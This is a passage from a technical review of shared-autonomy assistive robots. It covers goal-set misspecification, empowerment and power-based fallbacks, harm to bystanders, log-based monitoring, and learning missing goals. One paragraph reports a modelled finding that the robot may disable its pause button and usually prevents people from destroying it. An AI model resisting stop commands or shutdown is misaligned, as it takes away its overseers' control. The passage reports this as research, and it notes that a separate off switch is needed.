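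The formula can also take m from the sequential test, setting it to 0 before the alarm and 1 afterwards. Either way, the bonus depends entirely on the detector. If the list contains D, which lies directly beyond C, m stays near zero while the person approaches C, and the reformed bonus fails just as the old one did.

As of early December 2026, no published system seems to combine a misspecification detector with an empowerment objective. Recent designs work from a posterior over known goals. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* derives that the best level of assistance falls as goal uncertainty rises, and *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* averages the actions for all goals by their posterior probabilities. Heitzig and Potham come closest with a suggestion for future work. Their robot supports all possible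 goals equally, but it could weight them by its beliefs about what the person wants. How quickly it learned and unlearned those beliefs would determine where it fell between a purely empowering agent and an ordinary assistant. This design would also need a detector, since the beliefs could settle on the wrong goal.

### Freeing a person the assistant has blocked

The best evidence for switching to help that assumes no goal comes from Du and colleagues' grid world experiment. When the assistant's goal set did not include the person's true goal, the assistant sometimes blocked that goal and left the person waiting.

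| Starting position | Assistant | Success rate | Mean steps in successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | Goal inference, true goal missing | 92% | 4.51 |
| Corner | Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 |
| Centre | Goal inference, true goal missing | 55% | 3.30 |
| Centre | Empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Goal inference looks faster only because the averages exclude failed trials. If each failed trial counts as 1,000 steps, the mean from the centre is about 452.

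Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment would free these people. Handing back control wouldn't help, because the person can't move the block. Returning to the prior wouldn't help reliably either, since someone who only waits gives the assistant nothing new to learn from.

The trigger for the switch must work even when the person has stopped moving. In the five-action example, staying put is as improbable under A as pressing up, so seven idle steps in a row would set off the sequential test. A real model would also have to account for people who stop because they have arrived.

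A rough estimate suggests that such a switch would be worthwhile. Suppose a blocked person takes 3.3 steps to reach the block, waits for seven, and needs 4.8 more once the assistant switches to empowerment. From the centre, all trials with a missing goal would then average about 8.6 steps, with no failures. Goal inference takes 2.57 steps when the true goal is on the list, and empowerment takes 4.8 whether or not it is. Starting with goal inference and switching when necessary would therefore be quicker on average than using empowerment throughout, unless goals were missing in more than about 37% of tasks.

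This estimate assumes an accurate measure of empowerment. Du and colleagues also tried a substitute that takes less computation, the variance of the positions reached by random movement. With this substitute, people took 6.71 steps from the centre and 8.79 from the corner, and one trial in a hundred from the corner failed because the assistant had blocked the goal itself.

The substitute does much worse in larger worlds. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* extended the grid world from two blocks to five, seven and ten, where Du and colleagues' method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. In a simulated kitchen with a narrow corridor, it scored 5.1, compared with 69.3 for random actions and 91.3 for a method that learns to estimate effective empowerment. A fallback that estimates empowerment poorly could therefore be worse than no fallback, though the human in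 these experiments was simulated.

### Influence that the person can't use

Under the reformed bonus, the assistant may spend a long time with empowerment at full weight, so the flaws of the measure matter more than before. One flaw appeared in the example with seven irrelevant switches and four blocked goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the general result. With s switches, N goals and T time steps, the two policies score:

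switches work, goals blocked: T × log₂(s + 1)

goals reachable, switches frozen: log₂(NT + 1)

With seven switches and four goals, the gap grows from about 5 bits after three steps to about 25 after ten.

This is a constructed worst case. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal. They ranked the states by empowerment and by goal revelation, which measures how much the outcome reveals about the goal. The two rankings were strongly correlated, and the state with the highest revelation averaged the 98th percentile for empowerment. But the same state ranked first on both measures in only 57.8% of the environments, even though no outcome was irrelevant.

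Effective empowerment avoids the problem with the switches because it counts only the information that people's actual behaviour carries into the future. People who care about the four goals leave the switches alone, and when the goals are blocked, their attempts to reach one have no effect. Their effective empowerment is therefore zero when the goals are blocked and 2 bits when they are reachable, so the assistant would choose the right policy.

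However, the assistant can't estimate this from one trip. If someone always presses up, their actions never vary, so they carry no information. The estimate has to come from people with many different goals. The supporting theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* is also about averages. It shows that effective empowerment sets a lower bound on people's average reward if the horizon is long enough, every state is reachable and possible rewards are spread evenly over the states. One person's chance of reaching C could still be low.

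People also sometimes want to give up options. The same paper gives the example of having a child, which leaves a family with fewer choices of where to go on holiday but which nobody would want an assistant to prevent. In the hall, C might be an alcove with a single entrance. Far fewer places are within reach from inside it, so an assistant that steered for empowerment might keep the chair outside, much as the copilot with too large a bonus hovered instead of landing. It therefore seems safer to let the fallback change the person's surroundings but not steer the person.

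Like goal revelation, neither kind of empowerment can detect swapped controls. If the assistant exchanged left and right on the joystick, the person in the branching corridor would still have an empowerment of 3 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that no measure can guarantee people what they want if it stays the same when the outcomes of different goals are swapped. They note that Reddy and colleagues found a version of this problem in 2022 with randomly rearranged keys. Reddy and colleagues added a reward for commands that depend consistently on the situation, assuming that people give noisier commands through a confusing interface.

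### Measuring the goals a person could attain

A more direct remedy is to measure whether people could get what they might want. Heitzig and Potham define a person's power in two steps. For each possible goal, C is the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, discounted for delay. Their power is then:

power = log₂ [sum over possible goals of C^ζ]

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable outcomes, and the suggested value is 2. A person who can reach any of eight rooms for certain has 3 bits of power. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, their power is log₂(8 × 0.5²) = 1 bit, less than the 2 bits for four certain rooms. The seven switches add nothing, because none of them is a goal. Swapped controls reduce C to zero for someone who doesn't know about the swap.

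The list of possible goals has to be broad enough here that every state of the world belongs to some goal, so it would cover C in the hall. Unlike in goal inference, the robot doesn't try to guess which goal is the real one.

The measure also allows for people who choose unreliably. Suppose the robot can offer k options, each leading to a different outcome, and the person follows the Boltzmann model with a value of 1 for the outcome they want and 0 for the rest. Heitzig and Potham show that the best number of options is about:

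k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With ζ = 2, the assistant would offer 19 options to someone with β = 3, but only about two to someone with β = 1. An assistant that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer as many as possible.

All this requires a model of how the person would act for every possible goal, and that model can be wrong in the ways that caused the original problem. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) model people as acting partly from habit and partly by the Boltzmann model, and as expecting the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out. They don't add this last assumption for realism, but to give the robot an incentive to make commitments, such as labelling its buttons properly. In their 2026 paper, they warn that inaccurate models and goal sets could lead a robot to "wishful thinking", and they call for independent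 attempts to break the approach.

It also finds that the robot wouldn't always accept a stop command. In a simple model, the robot usually leaves its pause button working, but may disable the button if it expects people to press it too often or if people would lose too much power while the robot was paused. For most settings, the robot prevents people from destroying it. An assistant with this fallback would still need a separate off switch of the kind Carey proposed.

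### People the assistant isn't helping

Help for one person can get in another's way. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant in a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. The assistant served only the user. The researchers counted a bystander as disempowered if their effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant:

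| What the assistant can do | Layouts with disempowerment, empowerment objective | Layouts with disempowerment, goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The empowerment fallback often harms bystanders, but directed help harms them at least as often. The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, while those in the last two are large. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inference assistant froze the bystander because it treated their movements as noise. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze them, because its calculations already treated the bystander as moving at random.

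Some assistants pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the trial. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing the bystander would have done nothing for the user. An assistant that opens doors in a shared hall could cause similar harm, for example by blocking someone else's path with a door.

In a further test, Yang and colleagues gave equal weight to the user's and the bystander's empowerment in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. This joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but it significantly reduced the user's reward. The assistant would also have to know what actions each bystander can take. The method offers no way to derive the right weights, so designers would have to decide how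 much of the user's benefit to give up.

### Monitoring the fallback from logs

A designer can check from records of past use whether people keep getting what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a lower bound on goal revelation, the *satisfaction floor*, from two averages. P is the share of trips on which people attain the goal they are pursuing. K is the average number of goals that a trip satisfies, intended or not. With N possible goals, a trip satisfies any particular goal by chance with probability q = K/N, and the bound is:

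goal revelation ≥ P × log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) × log₂[(1 − P)/(1 − q)]

Suppose there are four rooms and every trip ends in exactly one of them, so q is 0.25. If people reach the room they want on 90% of trips, the floor is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. At 50% it is 0.21 bits, and at 25%, which is chance level, it is zero. A designer could compute the floor separately for trips with directed help and trips with the fallback, then check whether either floor drops after a software update.

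The floor rises again if people do worse than chance. With swapped controls and P = 0, it is 0.42 bits, because if people always miss the intended room, the room they reach can be ruled out. The designer therefore has to check that P is above q before treating a high floor as a good sign.

The calculation requires knowing which goal each person was pursuing, and it covers only the goals in the chosen set. If the logs record a trip to C as a failed trip to A, P falls, which would at least show that something is wrong. If the logs omit the trip because it has no label, the floor can stay high while everyone who wants C fails. Asking people afterwards whether they got where they wanted would help catch this. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn against training the assistant to raise the floor, since rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement.

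### Stopping where the text becomes unpredictable

Language models allow a simpler fallback, in which the assistant completes the obvious part of a text and leaves the rest to the person. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* does this for computer code. The researchers take a finished program, cut it at a random point and have a language model estimate the probability of the text that follows. They then train the assistant to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold:

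probability of the whole continuation > 2^(−η)

With η = 0.32, the threshold is 0.80. If the next three words have probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.90, the running products are 0.90, 0.86 and 0.77, so the assistant learns to write two words and stop. A reader learns little from predictable text about what the person will do next, so typing it gives the person little influence over the result. By stopping at the first real choice, the assistant leaves the person at a point where their next action matters more.

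Eighteen programmers compared this assistant, set to a looser threshold of η = 4, against one that suggested up to 20 words or word fragments at a time.

| Measure | Stops at unpredictable text | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

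Most participants (78%) said they would rather use the assistant that stopped early (p = 0.015). More of them also found its suggestions relevant, but that difference was not significant. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, which have short solutions that follow familiar patterns, so the right threshold for ordinary software may be different.

This method needs no list of goals, but it still relies on a model's confidence. If someone starts a program that looks like a standard sorting routine but intends to do something unusual, the model may assign the standard continuation a high probability and write it. The training uses no record of which suggestions people accepted or rejected, so the assistant doesn't learn to treat a run of rejections as a sign that it has misread the program. A designer could add a separate estimate of misspecification that rises with each rejection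 and raises the minimum probability required for a suggestion. After several rejections, the assistant would write only the most predictable text, or nothing.

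## Learning the missing goal and resuming directed help

An empowerment fallback can give someone more options, but it can't drive them to C. To take over the tedious part of the job again, the assistant needs a set of goals that includes the person's own. If the person has only switched from one listed goal to another, the set doesn't need to change. If their goal is missing, either the person has to demonstrate it or the system has to generate it.

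### Adding a goal from demonstrations

In the method of Zurek and colleagues, when β̂ is low for every goal in its set, the assistant leaves the person in full control and then asks them to demonstrate the task. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to fit a cost function to the demonstrations, adds that function to the set, and then estimates β for the new goal along with the old ones. Because every goal is a cost function, the assistant can add a skill such as pouring as easily as a destination. Computation grows linearly with the number of goals, although the assistant can plan for them in parallel.

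The fitting method, *deep maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, uses a neural network to compute the cost of a path. Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrated paths as probable as possible under the Boltzmann model. Each step lowers the cost of the demonstrated paths and raises the cost of the paths the model currently predicts. Once the predicted paths resemble the demonstrations, the two changes cancel out.

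In the five-action example, one number can replace the network: the advantage of an upward press over each other action when the goal is C. Suppose the person steers to C several times, and 40 of their 50 presses are up, with the rest spread evenly over the other actions. With β fixed at 1, the best-fitting advantage is ln 16, or 2.77, which gives an upward press a probability of 0.8. If all 50 presses had been up, the best-fitting advantage would be infinite, so a designer has to cap it. On the next trip, the assistant starts with a probability of 1% for "none of these" and 33% each for A, B and C. One upward press raises the probability of C to 84%, and a second raises it to 98%.

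Only presses left out of the fit can be used to test whether the new goal is right. Estimating β again from the same 50 presses would give exactly 1, because the fit set the value of an upward press so that β = 1 explains those presses best. A designer would also have to rescale the learned cost to match the others before using it, because the sharing rule gives no help at β̂ = 1.

### Results after five demonstrations

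Zurek and colleagues asked the 11 participants for five demonstrations of each unlisted task. In the last phase, the participants repeated the tasks with the learned cost functions. On the simple task, moving to an unlisted goal, they pressed fewer keys than without assistance. Their accuracy and efficiency didn't improve, perhaps because people can already do this task fairly well without it. On the complex task, pouring from a cup, the learned assistance reduced effort and improved efficiency, measured by the arm's squared speed.

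The significance tests (p < 0.0001 for effort and p = 0.0054 for efficiency) seem to pool the two tasks, so they don't establish the gains for pouring alone. The assisted trials also came after the demonstrations, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Still, this was the only condition that participants rated well on the unlisted tasks. The result is encouraging for people who could demonstrate the task with a simulated arm, but someone who can't pour with the arm unaided may not be able to provide five good demonstrations.

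Five was a fixed number, and a robot could instead work out when it has seen enough. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the regret of a learned policy as:

regret = (value of the best policy − value of the learned policy) / (value of the best policy − value of a random policy)

The robot doesn't know the true reward, so it draws many possible rewards from its posterior and calculates the regret under each. It stops asking for demonstrations when about 95% of these regret values are below a chosen limit, with a margin for the finite number of draws. In a five-by-five grid world, the bound on regret was close to zero after five or six demonstrations, each showing one correct action in one square.

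Trinh and colleagues compared this regret-bound rule with a stability rule, which stops once the learned policy no longer changes. The stability rule was much less accurate, because a policy can stay the same when successive demonstrations repeat the same information. Checking the policy against demonstrations held back from training was about as accurate as the regret bound but needed more demonstrations. In a study with 11 people, the regret bound required demonstrations in 22% of grid squares, compared with 45% for the stability rule and 64% for the held-back check.

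However, the bound assumes that the robot and the person share the same features. If the robot's model has no feature for wet floors, every reward it draws will leave them out, and the calculated regret can be close to zero even for a policy that drives through the puddle. The held-back demonstrations take more effort, but they can reveal this mistake.

### Generating goals during the task

Demonstrations take time, and the person has to do the whole task by hand before getting any help. Several newer systems instead propose goals as they run. The simplest source of these goals is a camera, which the system in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* has on the wrist of a robot arm. Software removes the table and background from the image, counts the objects, and groups the remaining points into that many clusters. The centre of each cluster becomes a possible goal, so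 an object newly placed on the table is included as soon as the camera sees it.

Eighteen people tested this system. On a task where a rival assistant had every object's location in advance, the camera system was nearly as fast as the rival and significantly faster than steering alone (p = 0.03). When the rival's list lacked the target, the camera system took much less time and effort than the rival (both p < 0.001). On a third task, where objects moved while people were stocking a shelf, the two assistants didn't differ significantly in time or effort.

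The camera solves the problem only for goals that are visible objects. The researchers gave the system the places where objects could be put down and assumed it counted the objects correctly. If it counted one too few, it might merge two neighbouring objects into a single goal halfway between them. The system also has no "none of these" option, so when the target is hidden from the camera, it would presumably behave like the rival system with the incomplete list and pull the arm towards something else.

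In *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023), a simulated home assistant uses a neural network to guess a person's goal. The network compares the home's initial and current states and proposes 20 possible goals, such as setting the kitchen table for three. A planner then predicts the person's next 15 steps for each goal. If the person does something that isn't in the plan for a goal, the assistant discards that goal. When no goals are left, or after 15 steps, the network proposes 20 more.

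The assistant chooses subgoals that would save time under many of the goals that are still possible. For example, it may hand plates to the person when it doesn't know which table they are for. It can also put back a fork that turns out to be unnecessary. In 100 test episodes, this method shortened tasks more than any other that didn't know the true goal. When ten people later replaced the simulated resident, the three methods tested with them ranked in the same order as before.

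A simple version of empowerment did poorly in these tests, which Puig and colleagues take as evidence that good help requires goal inference. But their version sampled goals at random and pursued the most common subgoal. It didn't calculate the information that a person's actions carry about future states, so the result is weak evidence about how well the fallback discussed here would work.

The test goals also came from the same five kinds of household task as the training goals. If the network proposes the right goal 1% of the time, a batch of 20 has an 18% chance of including it, and ten batches have an 87% chance. If the network never proposes it, more batches don't help. The assistant would keep replacing discarded goals with other familiar ones, while fetching whatever they had in common. A run of batches that empty unusually fast would be a good warning that the right goal is missing,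 but the method doesn't count them.

The language model in the system of Fu and colleagues has a much wider range. It receives a description of the scene and a history of completed and rejected goals, and several copies suggest goals in parallel. The system groups suggestions that mean the same thing and stops when its estimated coverage reaches 95%:

coverage = 1 − (number of goals suggested only once / total number of suggestions)

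With 40 suggestions, two of which occur only once, the coverage is exactly 95%. This estimates the chance that the model's next suggestion will repeat an earlier one, not the chance that the list contains the person's goal. A goal that the model never suggests has no effect on the figure. The system also drops goals suggested only once, so it may discard an unusual goal even when the model suggests it.

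When the person's input conflicts with every suggested goal, the system passes that information to the language model, and the next list of goals may include the right one. In the study with 12 people, one scene included tasks the system had no stored skills for. On the first run, participants had to steer the arm through the whole task. The system recorded their movements and used them to write code for later runs, and by the third run every participant succeeded. A competing system, in which people said their goal aloud, succeeded about 67% of the time.

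This approach combines generated goals with demonstrations, but the system needs to label each demonstration with the right goal. If the language model never generates "water the plant", the system might store the watering movement as a way to "move the jug" and repeat it the next time someone wants the jug moved.

### Why generated goals still need an alarm

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, separated choosing among candidates from generating them. They gave a language model 30 multiple-choice questions, with answers standing in for goals. When the candidates included the correct answer, a method that compared them in pairs always ranked it first. When a model generated the candidates, with no guarantee that the correct answer was among them, the same method was right 33% of the time, no better than cruder methods. The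 questions weren't about people's goals, but the results show that a method that ranks perfectly when the correct answer is included can still be wrong most of the time when it might be missing.

Generating goals makes missing goals rarer but, like a longer list, also makes it more likely that a wrong goal will fit by chance. Suppose someone presses five times, choosing at random among five actions each time. The chance that at least four presses go left, which would look like steering to A, is 0.7%. If the assistant can propose a goal to match any of the five actions, the chance that some goal fits this well rises to 3.4%.

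The model in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* corrects one source of this bias. It divides the weight of each new goal by the probability of proposing it, so a goal doesn't gain weight merely because the model is likely to propose it. This correction can't help a goal that the model never proposes. The researchers tested the model on a game in which 100 people guessed the word that someone was building from lettered blocks. In some rounds, the first few letters suggested the wrong word. People often held on to these early guesses, as did the model when it kept only two guesses at a time. The model tended to avoid this when it kept more guesses and proposed new ones at every step.

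An explicit option to reject every candidate is still useful in newer systems. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a robot generated ten possible action sequences and predicted their outcomes. A vision-language model then judged which outcome matched a written instruction, and could also choose "none of the above". Without calibration, the model sometimes chose a faulty sequence when it should have rejected them all.

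Yuan and colleagues used 80 labelled examples to set a probability threshold so that, in at least 85% of new cases, all the correct options would be above it. The robot acts if only one action is above the threshold, asks a question if several options are, and requests a human correction if only "none of the above" is. On a cup-sorting task, people had to intervene in 6% of steps, compared with 10% when they decided for themselves when to step in. The 85% guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones. The robot could also compare its options with a written instruction, which the wheelchair assistant doesn't have.

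A single rejection of every goal is informative when the list of goals is fixed. If the assistant can generate new goals, the alarm should therefore also track how many goals the assistant has tried and how often it has had to replace all of them.

### Data from the period of wrong help

The presses that the assistant recorded before the alarm don't demonstrate how the person would steer without it, because the person was reacting to its help. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) cites evidence that people explore how an assistive system behaves and adjust their inputs to get the result they want. They are in effect controlling a different machine than they would be without the assistant.

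In the hall, suppose the joystick can point in any direction and the assistant pushes left. To travel straight up towards C, the person has to press partly to the right:

| Assistant's share | Direction the person must press | Upward speed, compared with no push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Straight up | 100% |
| 0.2 | 14° to the right of up | 77% |
| 0.4 | 42° to the right of up | 45% |
| 0.5 | Directly right | 0% |

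At a share of 0.4, a learner that used only the joystick would place the missing goal far to the right of C. A learner that used only the chair's path would place it correctly if the person corrected perfectly for the push. But if the person just pressed up, the chair would drift 34° to the left, and the learner would place the goal near A. More data wouldn't fix the error, because it always goes in the same direction. In Trinh and colleagues' experiments, false declarations of sufficiency stayed below 5% until about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal, but that result is for noisy demonstrations, not a steady push.

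The safest way to collect new demonstrations is with the assistant's share of control at zero, as Zurek and colleagues do. Even then, the first few may be unusual. According to *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), negotiating control with an active assistant can cause mental friction and make people tense opposing muscles until they adapt. Someone who has just been fighting the wheelchair may keep pressing right for a while out of habit, so a practice run before recording seems worthwhile.

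Help from the fallback can also mislead the learner. If the assistant opens one door at the top of the hall and leaves another shut, the person's route depends on which door was open as well as where they wanted to go, so the learner should record the state of the doors with each press. Puig and colleagues faced a related problem because they trained their network on tasks that a software planner had carried out alone. Help would change the order of the steps, so they gave the network only the first and current states of the home.

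### What to require before help resumes

A new goal should predict what the person does next, not just what they have already done. The assistant can check this by reversing the alarm's running total, so that it measures how strongly the new presses favor the goal over random choice. Each upward press multiplies C's total by 4, so it passes 100 at the fourth press. If the person were pressing at random, the total would have at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

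A generator needs a higher threshold because each extra goal it proposes is another chance for a false match. If it can propose at most 20 goals, a threshold of 2,000 keeps the overall chance of a false match at 1%, and C needs six presses to reach it. With 200 goals, the threshold is 20,000 and C needs eight presses. The extra delay is small compared with the harm of starting to help with the wrong goal again.

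Passing this test shows only that the goal fits the presses better than random choice does. A listed goal that lies partly in the right direction could pass it too, so the enlarged set should also pass the test that raised the alarm, run on the new presses. D, which lies straight beyond C, would pass both tests until the person stops, so the assistant needs to see at least one complete trip without steering help. If people who have reached their goal stay put 80% of the time, and people still heading for D do so 10% of the time, three idle steps favour C by 512 to 1.

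Directed help should also be better than the help it replaces. Trinh and colleagues' second stopping rule requires a learned policy to beat a known baseline by a chosen percentage with high confidence. With the fallback as the baseline, the assistant would resume directed help only if, under nearly all the rewards it still considered plausible, driving to C was worth, say, 20% more to the person than opening doors. This rule has the same weakness as the regret bound, so it can't replace the test on new presses.

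The assistant can run all these checks without moving the chair. *GUIDER* separates estimating what a person wants from deciding whether to intervene. With that design, the assistant could calculate the help it would give for C and compare it with what the person does. It should then show the person the goal and let them reject it because, as *Legible Shared Autonomy* points out, people otherwise notice a wrong inference late.

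The first directed help should be weak enough for the person to override. Fu and colleagues keep the assistant's share at 10% for this reason. The assistant can raise its share over several successful trips, using the separate thresholds for leaving and resuming directed help so that one slip doesn't return it to the fallback. Learning a new goal can also change how the system handles the old ones. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after every round of learning, and they leave half of the robot's proposed actions unmodified so that it keeps its existing abilities. The wheelchair assistant would need new false-alarm tests for A and B after adding C, because an upward slip on the way to A would then count as evidence for C.
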